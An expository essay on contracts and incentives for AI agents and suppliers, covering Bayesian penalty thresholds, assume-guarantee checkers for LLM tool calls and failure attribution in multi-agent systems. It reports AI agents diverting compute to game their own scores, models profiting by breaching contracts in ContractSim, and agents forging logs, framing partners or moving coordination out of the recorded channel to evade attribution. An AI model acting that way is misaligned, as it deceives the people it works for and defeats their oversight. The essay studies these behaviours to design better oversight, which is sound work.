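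Even if every buyer chooses well for itself, the total amount of verification may be wrong. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents can divert some of their firm's computing power to a task that improves their own score but not the firm's profit. Diversion across the economy adds to the risk of a disaster that hurts all firms. Each firm takes that risk as given, so it ignores how its spending on AI and on verifying what the AI does affects other firms.

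More verification alone doesn't necessarily help. If every firm verifies more, the agents do more useful work, and firms want more workers. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise and the agents' useful work becomes less profitable. Since the agents care partly about profit, some of the diversion returns. Pinter shows that welfare can rise if all firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, which reduces diversion without reducing useful output. A buyer and a supplier can't arrange this in their own contract, because most of the benefit goes to other firms.

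## Telling a breach from bad luck

Random audits keep the cost of checking down but leave most jobs unaudited. For those, the buyer knows only whether the batch passed the acceptance test, and one batch in ten fails even when the work is done carefully.

### What a failure proves

Suppose that one supplier in ten always works carelessly and the rest are always careful. If 1,000 of them each deliver a batch, the 100 careless suppliers produce 50 failures and the 900 careful ones produce 90. A supplier whose batch failed is therefore careless with probability 50/140, or 36%. This is Bayes' rule, and applying it again gives 74% after two failures in a row and 93% after three.

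The calculation is easier in odds. The odds of carelessness start at 1 to 9. Each failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each pass multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. After *f* failures and *s* passes, they are

*(1/9) × 5^f × (5/9)^s*.

Two failures in a row are fairly strong evidence of constant carelessness, but two failures and 18 passes put its probability below 0.01%. A buyer that wants a penalty has a reason to show the adjudicator only the two failures, so the adjudicator needs the whole record.

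The probability that a supplier is careless also depends on the starting odds. If only one supplier in 100 is careless, three failures in a row raise that probability to 56% instead of 93%. The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If the same corrupt source file spoiled all three batches, the second and third failures add very little evidence.

### Reviewing twenty jobs at once

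The buyer can wait for a longer record before it penalises the supplier. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, compared this to a quality control chart in a factory. The buyer pays the normal fee for *R* jobs whatever the results, then counts the successes. If careful work succeeds at rate *a*, the supplier passes the review with at least *Ra − B* successes, where *B* is a margin for bad luck. A supplier that fails the review pays a penalty here, whereas in Radner's model it gets worse terms for a while.

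With 20 jobs and a margin of 3, the supplier needs at least 18 − 3 = 15 successes, so it pays if six or more jobs fail. The table shows how often each kind of supplier pays under this rule and three others.

| Penalty starts at | Always careful | Careless on 5 jobs | Careless on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures | 4.3% | 36.3% | 99.4% |
| 6 failures | 1.1% | 17.2% | 97.9% |
| 7 failures | 0.2% | 6.5% | 94.2% |
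| 8 failures | 0.04% | 1.9% | 86.8% |

The review separates the two extremes very well but often misses a supplier that is only occasionally careless. A supplier that is careless on five of the 20 jobs has four failures on average and avoids the penalty 83% of the time. Carelessness saves the supplier 10 per job. A penalty of 207 is enough to deter carelessness on all 20 jobs, but deterring it on five takes about 311. Deterring it on a single job takes about 940, because that job affects whether the supplier is penalized only when the other 19 produce exactly five failures.

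Even a penalty of 940 isn't enough if the supplier sees the results as they come in. With no failures after 15 jobs, it can't reach six, so it can do the last five as badly as it likes. After a sixth failure, the penalty is already due, so it has no reason to take care on the remaining jobs. Radner noticed both problems and suggested rewarding successes above the quota and making the penalty grow with the shortfall. Taken to its limit, that leads back to charging 25 for every failed batch. This gives the supplier the same incentive on every job, but it costs a careful supplier 50 over 20 jobs, compared with about 11 under the review with a penalty of 940.

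If the supplier can't run the test, the buyer could instead keep the results private until the review. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, confirm that a principal that can commit can achieve more with private results than with public ones. But they find the gain is small, in the sense that the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate in both cases as the parties become more patient.

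Reviewing more jobs at a time also helps distinguish carelessness from bad luck. Radner's margin grows more slowly than the number of jobs. If the penalty applies at 21 failures in 100 jobs, fewer than one careful supplier in 1,000 pays it, while a supplier that is careless on a quarter of its jobs pays it about 44% of the time. But a longer review delays the penalty, which makes it a weaker deterrent for a supplier that cares little about the distant future.

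Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, never closes the record. In Rubinstein's example, a tax authority can't tell evasion from an honest oversight. If accidents happen at rate *α*, the authority punishes an offence at time *t* + 1 only if the share of offences up to time *t* exceeds

*α + √(2kα(1 − α) × ln(ln t) / t)*, with *k* greater than 1.

With *α* = 0.1 and *k* = 1.1, the limit is about 20% after 20 jobs and 12% after 1,000. If the margin were fixed, an offender could stay within it forever, and without a margin the authority would never stop punishing honest people. With a margin that shrinks at this rate, the authority eventually catches the offender and punishes an honest person only a finite number of times. But a finite number can still be large. A supplier that is careless on one job in 100 fails 10.4% of the time and would, on average, stay within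 the limit for about 29,000 jobs. Rubinstein's players care only about their long-run average, so no finite number of jobs matters to them.

### Why careful suppliers sometimes have to pay

When parties do care when things happen, deterring breaches requires sometimes punishing the innocent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this with a cartel. Its members agree to limit output to keep the price high, but they can't see each other's output. They see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. They agree that whenever the price drops below a trigger, they will all produce more and accept low profits for a fixed period before returning to the agreement.

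In equilibrium nobody cheats. Every member can work out that the others had no reason to, so when the price falls they all know that weak demand caused it, and they start the price war anyway. If they didn't, members could produce too much without risk and the agreement would collapse. Green and Porter give an example with about one price war a year, each lasting ten weeks, and numbers close to Porter's estimates for American railways in the 1880s.

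An adjudicator that relies on Bayes' rule can undo a contract in the same way. Suppose the penalty works so well that every supplier is careful. The adjudicator's prior probability of carelessness is then zero, and no number of failures will raise it. If it penalises only suppliers it believes to be careless, it will never penalise anyone, and once suppliers realise this, they have no reason to be careful. The adjudicator should therefore apply the threshold in the contract, even when it is fairly sure that the supplier was unlucky.

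If carelessness saves a supplier *g*, and the evidence that triggers the penalty is *L* times as likely after careless work as after careful work, the smallest penalty that deters carelessness still costs a careful supplier *g/(L − 1)* on average. With *g* at 10 and a single failed test as the evidence, *L* is 5 and the cost is 10/4 = 2.5 per job. Better evidence has a higher *L* and lowers this cost, but the cost reaches zero only if careful work never produces the evidence.

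### Setting the threshold

If the parties only want the right verdict on a past record, the adjudicator should penalise when the odds of carelessness exceed the harm of a wrongful penalty divided by the harm of a missed breach. In a record of 20 jobs, each extra failure replaces a pass and so multiplies the odds by 9. If one supplier in ten is always careless, the probability of carelessness is 32% at six failures, 81% at seven and 97% at eight. If the two errors are equally bad, the adjudicator should therefore penalise at seven or more failures. The threshold rises to eight if a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad as a missed breach, and falls to six if a missed breach is three times as bad as a wrongful penalty.

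The answer is different for deterrence, which depends on the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, not on how many suppliers are careless. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that in standard theory, punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty damage deterrence equally. For always careless and always careful suppliers, this gap is widest at six failures, at 96.8 percentage points.

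If the buyer is worried only about a supplier that is always careless, raising the threshold to eight requires a small increase in the penalty, from 207 to about 230, and lowers a careful supplier's expected payment from 2.3 to 0.1 per review. But deterring carelessness on five jobs would then take a penalty of about 2,700. The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on which kind of breach the buyer expects, and a supplier that has read the contract will probably choose to be careless occasionally rather than always.

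Counting failures is enough only if all jobs are alike. If some files are much dirtier than others, the adjudicator should multiply the likelihood ratios of the individual jobs, so that a failure on a clean file counts for more. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test catches more breaches at the same false alarm rate. Jeong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics*, prove that the best contract with two payment levels uses such a test when the agent chooses between high and low effort. One of their examples is a health insurer that pays a patient to exercise but sees only weekly weights. The difference between the two payments must be larger when the test's two error rates make it less informative, and when the patient has to wait longer for the money.

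### Writing excuses into the contract

Some bad luck has a cause that the parties can name in advance, such as an outage at the postal register. Engineers write terms of this kind as assume-guarantee contracts. The assumption *A* describes what the environment must provide, the guarantee *G* describes what the agent must then do, and a breach occurs only if

*A holds and G fails*.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply this form to an agent's tool calls. They divide the facts in the trace into those the agent decides, such as which tool it calls and with what input, and those its environment determines, such as tool results, permissions and other agents' actions. An assumption can refer only to the second group. A program turns each contract into a checker, which can block a bad call or evaluate a finished trace.

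In a test of customer-service procedures, the checker raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 32% to 98%. The agent completed 90% of the permitted tasks, compared with 91% without the checker. The method covers only rules that a program can check from the trace, and it assumes the log is accurate. The test measured whether agents follow procedures, so it is weak evidence of how well the method handles a disputed excuse.

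If an assumption is too broad, its failure can excuse unrelated breaches. Suppose the data-cleaning contract assumes that the register is always available and requires the supplier to look up every missing address. The supplier skips 400 look-ups on Monday, and the register goes down for a minute on Friday. A live checker would report a violation on Monday, but under Xiao and colleagues' rule for finished traces, there was no breach because the assumption failed. The contract should excuse only the look-ups that the outage prevented, with a clause such as "If the register was unavailable when the supplier queried an address, and again an hour later, the supplier may leave that address blank."

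The supplier may also be able to make the assumption fail. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found that programs for designing controllers automatically often produce controllers that do this. In their example, a robot must keep visiting two corners of a small maze, on the assumption that a second robot can keep visiting two others. A standard tool produced a strategy in which the first robot permanently blocks the second one's way. The assumption fails, so the first robot has met its specification without doing its job. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) has an example closer to a trade, in which a system must grant every request, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats one before it has been granted. If the system grants nothing, the other side cannot keep to the assumption.

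A supplier could do the same by flooding the register with queries until it refuses to answer, then claiming an outage. Majumdar and colleagues add a duty to always leave the environment able to satisfy the assumption. They show that a single trace can't establish whether a strategy meets this duty, because the answer depends on what else could have happened, so an adjudicator with only a log would have trouble applying it. A limit of 100 queries a minute is cruder, but the register's records can prove a violation.

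### Who has to prove the excuse

If only the supplier saw the outage, it bears the burden of proof and can ask the register for a signed record of the outage. The contract can require the supplier to object to defects in the buyer's raw file on receipt, while both sides still have the same copy.

No burden of proof works well for an event that leaves a record only in the supplier's own files, like the hidden spoilage in ContractSim. An honest supplier can't prove that the event happened, and if the buyer has to disprove it, any supplier can use the excuse. It may be simpler to drop the excuse and pay the supplier more for taking the risk. If such events spoil an extra 4% of careful batches and each failure costs the supplier 25, raising the fee by 1 covers the average loss. Alternatively, the excuse can depend on a related fact that both sides can check, such as a published price index instead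 of what the caterer says it paid for tomatoes.

### When nobody knows the failure rates

All these thresholds rely on knowing that careful work fails 10% of the time and careless work 50%. A new buyer might estimate the failure rate for careful work from 20 trial jobs. If two of them fail, the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If the true rate were 30%, a penalty at six failures would punish a careful supplier in 58% of reviews.

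The failure rates can also change over time. If the buyer's files become messier and careful work starts to fail 20% of the time, the chance that a careful supplier pays rises from 1.1% to 19.6%. If better language models instead cut the failure rate of careless work to 20%, the same review catches only 19.6% of suppliers that are careless on every job. The theory gives little help here, because Radner's proof assumes that conditions are independent across jobs and follow the same odds throughout, and Green and Porter assume a stable industry.

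Both sides can also skew the rates in their favour. A buyer that collects the penalties gains by sending its worst files, and a supplier that can turn down jobs gains by accepting only easy ones. Assigning files at random, or scoring their difficulty before either side knows the result, removes much of this opportunity.

A reference agent can provide a baseline that changes with the conditions. The buyer gives a known, careful agent a random sample of the same files in the same week and compares failure rates. If both agents fail more often than usual, the files are probably the cause. However, the reference agent's results also vary by chance. If it does as many jobs as the supplier, the variance of the difference is twice that of the supplier's result alone. With five times as many jobs, the variance is only a fifth higher than the supplier's alone, but the buyer has to pay for the extra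 jobs. The reference agent may also share the supplier's blind spots if both run on the same model.

Baselines that take less work to build involve more guesswork. *Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies a client that pays a firm to train a classifier and can't see how much data the firm used. The client trains classifiers on small samples, extrapolates their accuracy to larger ones, and uses these estimates to set the accuracy the firm must reach. Contracts based on the estimates generally performed well, though some failed. Public benchmarks can also provide a baseline, but *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* warns that real requests are much more varied than benchmark questions.

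The ideal comparison replays the same events with a different agent. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues did this in ContractSim, where a careful caterer still broke the contract in 2.8% of games. They compared each model's earnings with those of the reference caterer on the same history. With a customer that paid as long as the food arrived, Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 8.3 less than the reference, which fits the finding that most of its breaches were planning failures. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 5.0 and 5.7 more, as expected of caterers that profited by breaching. A buyer can replay a data file, but to replay a kitchen's spoilage it would need records that only the caterer has.

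## Finding which of several agents is at fault

A reference agent can help show that a batch failed through carelessness, but not which agent was careless if several worked on it. The adjudicator then has to decide which agent, and which of its actions, caused the failure, a task computer scientists call attribution.

Suppose two agents from different companies now handle the missing addresses in the data-cleaning job. One, the finder, fills in each address and cites the order it came from. The other, the checker, compares the address with that order, then approves the record or sends it back. For one customer, the finder invents an address and cites an order that doesn't exist. The checker approves the record without looking up the order. The buyer discovers the false address and rejects the batch.

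### The counterfactual test

The usual test asks whether correcting an action would have prevented the failure. Lawyers call it the but-for test. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it in terms of a trace *τ*. Let *τ′* be what would have happened if agent *a* had acted correctly at step *i* and every later step had followed from that. Let *Z* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The pair *(a, i)* is a decisive error if

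*Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0*.

By this test, both the finder and the checker are at fault. The finder made a decisive error when it invented a value, because the buyer would have accepted a blank field. The checker made another when it approved the record, because it would have sent the record back if it had opened the order.

The test can also find no agent at fault. Suppose the buyer rejects any batch with a false address, and two finders each invent one. If either had left its field blank, the buyer would still have rejected the batch because of the other's false address, so the test clears both. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) retell a similar story from Joseph Halpern's book *Actual Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters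 it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, deal with joint errors by blaming the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That works if one finder invented 40 addresses and the other invented one, but it can't show which of two equal errors to blame.

Some failures involve no wrong action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many individually reasonable actions, and concludes that only the participating agents as a group can be held responsible for it. For example, the finder might shorten "Street" to "St" to fit a form, and the checker's software might then expand "St" to "Saint".

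### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a broader test, called actual causality. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) starts from a version of it in which a set of actions *A* is a cause of a failure if two conditions hold. Changing *A* while keeping some other actions, *W*, as they really were would have prevented the failure, and no smaller part of *A* meets that condition. By this test, the two finders' inventions are a cause together, although neither is a cause alone.

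Hana Chockler and Halpern used such causes to define a degree of responsibility. If *m* of the actions in *A* belong to an agent, its degree is the highest value of

*m / (|A| + |W|)*

over all the causes it takes part in, where *|A|* and *|W|* are the numbers of actions in the two sets. Each of the two finders scores 1/2. The finder and the checker in the original example score 1 each, because each one's action was a cause by itself.

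*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses these degrees in a system for auditing teams of robots and language models, and points out that they need not add up to one. They therefore can't be treated as shares of a penalty. If a contract multiplied a penalty of 100 by each agent's degree, the two finders would pay 100 in total, while the finder and the checker would pay 200, even though the buyer lost one batch in each case.

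Triantafyllou and colleagues extend the theory to agents that act in turn, each with a limited view of events. They found that the Halpern–Pearl definition can blame an agent that had no control over the outcome. In their example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because, with the poison still in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. A checker that has time to check only one of two files is in the same position if the finder sees which file it picks and invents addresses in the other.

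Under their own definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have known the same things when it acted in the altered history, and *A* and *W* together must be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is excluded. In simulated card games where the team under study made 12 moves, the Halpern–Pearl definition violated the rule about knowledge for at least two moves in half of the games.

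An agent may also be able to reduce its own degree of responsibility by having a backup action that would cause the same harm. Suppose an assassin poisons the water, and would have poisoned it an hour later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim requires changing two of the assassin's actions, so the formula gives 1/2 instead of 1, even though the backup plan makes the assassin more determined. A finder could lower its degree in the same way with a line of code that invents an address on a second pass whenever the first pass leaves a blank. Triantafyllou and colleagues prevent this by not counting an agent's own actions in *W*, which brings the degree back to 1.

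Exact answers take too long to compute in large cases. Du and Chen's search takes twice as long with each extra candidate action and can handle about eight actions in one second. Triantafyllou and Radanovic estimate the degrees of responsibility within a fixed computing budget. They found that even unlimited computing may not give a good estimate if nobody can reconstruct the chance events behind the failure.

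### How well language models find the culprit

An adjudicator with thousands of disputes would probably give the log to a language model and ask who was at fault. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests this on 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The best methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the rule for joint errors, report that step accuracy fell from about 15% on logs of ten steps to almost zero on logs of nearly 100.

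This was difficult partly because the logs recorded what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that developers could not reliably identify the agent at fault from such logs in at least 21% of cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with complete traces of 220 failures and copies of the systems that a method can rerun. A model that could search the complete traces named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Most of the drop came from the missing inputs, since removing only those lowered the figures to 56% and 19%. A contract that involves several agents should therefore require a log of what each one received.

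Re-running the system raised accuracy a little further, to 67% and 33%. All these figures assume that the method is given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy was 61% and 28%, even with re-running.

EMFA, a newer method that Liao and colleagues published in October 2026, works on the Who&When logs without the correct answers. It starts from the final failure and traces backwards which steps relied on information from which others. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have rescued the task.

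| Logs | Tested by | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant, outputs only | Chen and colleagues | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, complete traces | Chen and colleagues | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, complete traces and re-running | Chen and colleagues | 67% | 33% |
| Who&When, 58 logs from a hand-crafted system | Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% |
| Who&When, 126 logs from generated systems | Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% |

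EMFA finds the right step far more often than the first methods tested on Who&When, but its lead over the methods that followed them is small. On the generated logs, three earlier methods named the right agent slightly more often than EMFA. On the hand-crafted logs, EMFA's step accuracy is 3.45 percentage points higher than the previous best, a difference of two logs out of 58. Random guessing finds the right step in 4% of the hand-crafted logs and 19% of the generated ones, so EMFA's 33% on the hand-crafted logs may be more impressive than its step accuracy on the generated ones.

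Before penalizing an agent, the adjudicator has to establish that the agent did something the contract forbids. It therefore needs to identify the step at which the violation occurred, as well as the agent responsible.

A model may also accuse somebody when nobody is at fault. Du and Chen showed language models 300 simulated accidents with no culprit. The models named one every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer. These were fairly old models, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. We can't use Who&When or TraceElephant to check this, because every failure in them has a culprit.

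### What the experts agree on

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human experts, who often disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one might expect a web search where another would accept a program. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer understate how good models are, since they mark reasonable alternatives as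 wrong.

Annotators can agree closely on which error in a failed run was critical. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement among three annotators was 0.91 on customer-service tasks, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming tasks, which averaged 120. Customer-service agents also have written policies to follow, which may have helped as much as the shorter logs.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) doesn't need the experts because it creates failures on purpose. It replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, it keeps the result only if the run now fails. The error that caused each of its 12,326 failures is therefore known. But *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these failures have several acceptable answers. An injected error can cause a failure that a later agent could still have prevented.

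### Running the failure again

A model that reads a log can only guess what would have happened otherwise. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can separate a cause from a coincidence this way. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment before the suspected error, change only that, and let it run. (The re-runs in TraceElephant continued for only three steps after the change, which may explain why they helped so little.)

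A restored system can behave differently from the original if the saved state leaves something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

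An adjudicator should therefore first re-run the job with nothing changed and compare the result with the log. Comparing re-runs with each other isn't enough, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

If a hosted language model did the work, an exact replay may be impossible, so the adjudicator needs several runs of each version. If the finder's job succeeds in six of ten unchanged re-runs, one successful run with the finder's error corrected proves very little. Ten successes in ten corrected runs would be better evidence, but the finder could still argue that its action usually did no harm.

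### One trace under two rules

Suppose the adjudicator has a perfect log of the false address and can replay it exactly:

1. A coordinator asks the finder for a customer's missing address.
2. The finder invents one and cites an order that doesn't exist.
3. The checker approves the record without opening the order.
4. The coordinator sends the batch, and the buyer rejects it.

Under the Who&When rule, which Liao and colleagues also use, the agent at fault is the one that made the earliest decisive error. Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved the batch, and step 2 came first, so the finder is at fault.

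TraceElephant's rule places fault at the point where failure became inevitable. If a later agent has an explicit duty to catch mistakes, an earlier mistake is still recoverable until that agent misses it, so the later agent is at fault. Chen and colleagues give almost this example, in which they blame a verifier for overlooking a made-up fact.

The facts are the same in both cases. A method that always names the finder would be right on one benchmark and wrong on the other, which is a reason not to compare scores between them. The conflict is probably common, since Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role included checking or coordination stayed silent through the decisive error and was not blamed.

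In Du and Chen's own system, a verdict has separate entries for an agent's duty, its breach, the effect of that breach, and the harm, so the system can hold both the finder and the checker at fault. In their tests on teams of language models solving maths problems, an agent that made an error and one that had a duty to catch it were jointly culpable in 138 of 145 failures. Changing only the standard of duty, while keeping the causes the same, flipped 69.8% of the verdicts on who was culpable.

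The contract therefore has to state the rule, and the choice affects how the agents behave. If only the finder pays, the checker can approve everything unread. If only the checker pays, the finder can invent addresses for free. The contract could instead give each of them a separate duty:

*"The finder pays for every address that does not match the order it cites, whether or not the checker caught it. The checker pays for every such address that it approved."*

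To apply this clause, the adjudicator only has to open the cited order and look at the checker's approval. It doesn't have to decide which error was decisive.

The more accurate the finder is, the larger the checker's penalty must be. Suppose opening an order costs the checker 1, one address in 20 is false, and the buyer discovers half of the false ones that get through. A checker that approves everything saves 1 per record and pays the penalty on 2.5% of records, so the penalty must be at least 1/0.025 = 40. If the finder improves until only one address in 100 is false, the checker would pay on only 0.5% of records, so the penalty must rise to 200.

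### Agents that hide their fault

The agents in Who&When and TraceElephant were trying to cooperate, and their failures were unintentional. None of them had money at stake or a reason to blame a partner. Nobody knows how accurate these methods would be if agents wrote their messages with a later dispute in mind.

Attribution doesn't have to be perfect to deter carelessness, but it has to stay well above chance. Suppose three agents share a job, and one of them can save 10 by being careless, which raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%. After a failure, a model names one agent, and that agent pays a penalty *t*. Let *r* be the probability that it names the careless agent when carelessness caused the failure. It spreads the blame for unlucky failures evenly. Carelessness doesn't pay if

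*0.4 × r × t ≥ 10*.

The penalty has to be 25 with perfect attribution and about 38 with 66% accuracy. If a careless agent can hide the evidence well enough that the model can only guess among the three agents, the penalty has to be 75. A contract that set it at 38 based on the benchmark results would then set it too low.

Du and Chen came closest to testing hostile agents. They forged entries in simulated incident logs, and when the logs were unsigned, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. When each agent had to sign its messages and the log was sealed at regular intervals, the forgeries did not change the verdict. Deleting entries made the verdict less precise, but the system flagged every deletion and identified the author of the missing entry.

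An agent can also frame another without altering the log. A dishonest finder could behave well until the checker sends a routine progress message, then invent addresses and cite that message as its reason. The failure would not have happened without the message, so the counterfactual test counts the innocent checker as a cause. Such attacks gave an innocent agent the full degree of responsibility in all 600 of Du and Chen's simulated incidents. Their system still never found the victim culpable, because it also requires proof that the accused agent broke one of its own duties.

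These results depend on nobody stealing the signing keys, the auditor being able to replay the systems exactly, and the agents influencing each other only through the recorded channel. When the simulated agents moved 31% of their coordination outside that channel, the system could not trace some of the responsibility, though it still blamed nobody falsely. Du and Chen also wrote the attacks themselves, and a language model trying to avoid a penalty might find others.

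### Signals that tell agents apart

Sometimes there is no useful trace, and the parties have only results that everyone can see. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin studied this situation in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), using repeated games in which players never see each other's actions, only a public signal that depends partly on chance. To punish one player without punishing the rest, the players need signals that respond differently to different players' deviations.

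Suppose one agent repairs the dates and another the addresses, and the public signal is the result of a test. Either agent saves 10 by being careless. The table gives the probability of each result.

| | Pass | Fail, mostly on dates | Fail, mostly on addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Date agent careless | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Address agent careless | 50% | 15% | 35% |

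No result proves who was careless, but the contract can give both agents a reason to take care. After a failure, the agent responsible for the main type of error pays the other an amount *t*. If both are careful, these payments cancel out on average. A careless date agent expects to pay 0.35*t* and receive 0.15*t*, for a net loss of 0.2*t*. If *t* is 50, the agent expects to lose 10, which is enough to make care worthwhile. By symmetry, the same payment works for the address agent.

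Now suppose the test reports only a pass or a fail. Carelessness by either agent lowers the chance of a pass from 90% to 50%, so a failure is equally likely whichever agent was careless. If the date agent pays the address agent after a failure, the date agent has a reason to be careful, but the address agent gains from a failure. If the address agent pays instead, the date agent gains from a failure, so no payment between the two can make both careful.

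The general condition is called pairwise identifiability. For agents *i* and *j*, write down the signal probabilities for each action that *i* could take while everyone else follows the agreement, one action per row, and call the table *Πᵢ*. Do the same for *j*, and stack the two tables to get *Πᵢⱼ*. The agents are pairwise identifiable if

*rank(Πᵢⱼ) = rank(Πᵢ) + rank(Πⱼ) − 1*,

where the rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. The 1 comes off because both tables include the row in which everyone complies. With the three-way test, each agent's table has rank 2 and the stacked table has rank 3, so the condition holds. With a pass-or-fail test, the stacked table has only two columns, so its rank can't exceed 2 and the condition fails.

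This condition is much less demanding than the detectable-deviations condition for game contracts, which requires that two agents' deviations never lead to the same state. Here every result can occur no matter which agent was careless, as long as each agent's carelessness shifts the probabilities in a different direction. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that, under some further technical conditions, sufficiently patient players can then sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. The players punish a suspected deviator by shifting its future gains to the others, so the group as a whole loses almost nothing.

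A buyer can sometimes create such signals when it designs the job. Having the test program report the type of error takes very little work, and the order database can record whether the checker opened each order. The members of Green and Porter's cartel can't do this. The market price falls by the same amount whichever member overproduces, so they have to punish everyone with a price war.

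## Paying a group when no one's fault can be shown

When a batch fails a pass-or-fail test, the date agent and the address agent look equally guilty, and no payment between the two can make both of them careful. The contract can still reward or penalise them as a group. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) works out how effective this can be when only the team's joint output can be verified. The difficulty is free riding, in which an agent that slacks off keeps everything it saves but shares the loss with the rest of the team.

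### Why sharing the output is not enough

Suppose two agents choose efforts *e₁* and *e₂*. Their joint output is worth *e₁ + e₂*, and an effort of *e* costs the agent *e²/2*. Their total gain, the value of the output minus both costs, is highest when each chooses an effort of 1. The output is then worth 2 and the costs add up to 1, so the gain is 1.

If they split the output equally, an extra unit of effort earns the agent only half a unit. Each agent maximises *(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e²/2* and chooses an effort of 0.5. The output is 1, each agent's cost is 0.125, and the total gain is 0.75. Each ends up with 0.375 instead of 0.5, but neither can do better by changing only its own effort.

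An unequal split makes things worse. An agent with share *s* chooses effort *s*, and the shares add to 1, so total effort is 1 instead of 2 under any split. An equal split produces that effort at the lowest cost. Larger teams lose more. Ten agents with equal shares choose an effort of 0.1 each and gain 0.95 in total instead of the 5 they could have gained.

Holmström proved that no formula works if it always pays out exactly the whole output, even one that cuts pay sharply when output falls below 2. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. Suppose, for example, that one agent lowers its effort from 1 to 0.9. It saves 0.095, and output falls to 1.9. To deter this, its pay must be at least 0.095 lower at an output of 1.9 than at 2. But nobody can tell which agent slacked off, so the other agent's pay must also fall by at least 0.095. Total pay would have to fall by at least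 0.19, but it can fall by only 0.1, the amount of output lost.

The result depends on having a single measure of output. The discussion paper *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a contract can usually share out everything and still get efficient effort if the number of verifiable measures is greater than

*(total number of choices the agents make) / (number of agents − 1)*.

Three agents with one choice each therefore need two measures, and two agents need three.

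### A group target with a penalty paid to an outsider

Holmström's remedy drops the requirement that the team keep all of its output. For example, a contract could pay each agent 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, with an outsider collecting whatever the team forfeits. An agent that slacks off now saves at most 0.5 and loses 1, so each agent will work if it expects the other to work.

But they may not expect that. If one agent does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2 to reach the target. That would cost it 2 and earn it 1, so it also does nothing. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that an agent might instead work harder to make up for a lazy colleague. In this example, if one agent puts in only 0.6, its partner still gains by putting in the remaining 1.4, which costs it 0.98 and earns it 1.

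A smoother version avoids this by paying each agent the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each agent then bears the full loss from its own slacking, so it chooses an effort of 1 whatever the other does. *Incentive Contracts and Peer Effects in the Workplace* (2024) finds that incentives this strong produce efficient effort when output has no random component. When output is random, they expose risk-averse workers to too much risk.

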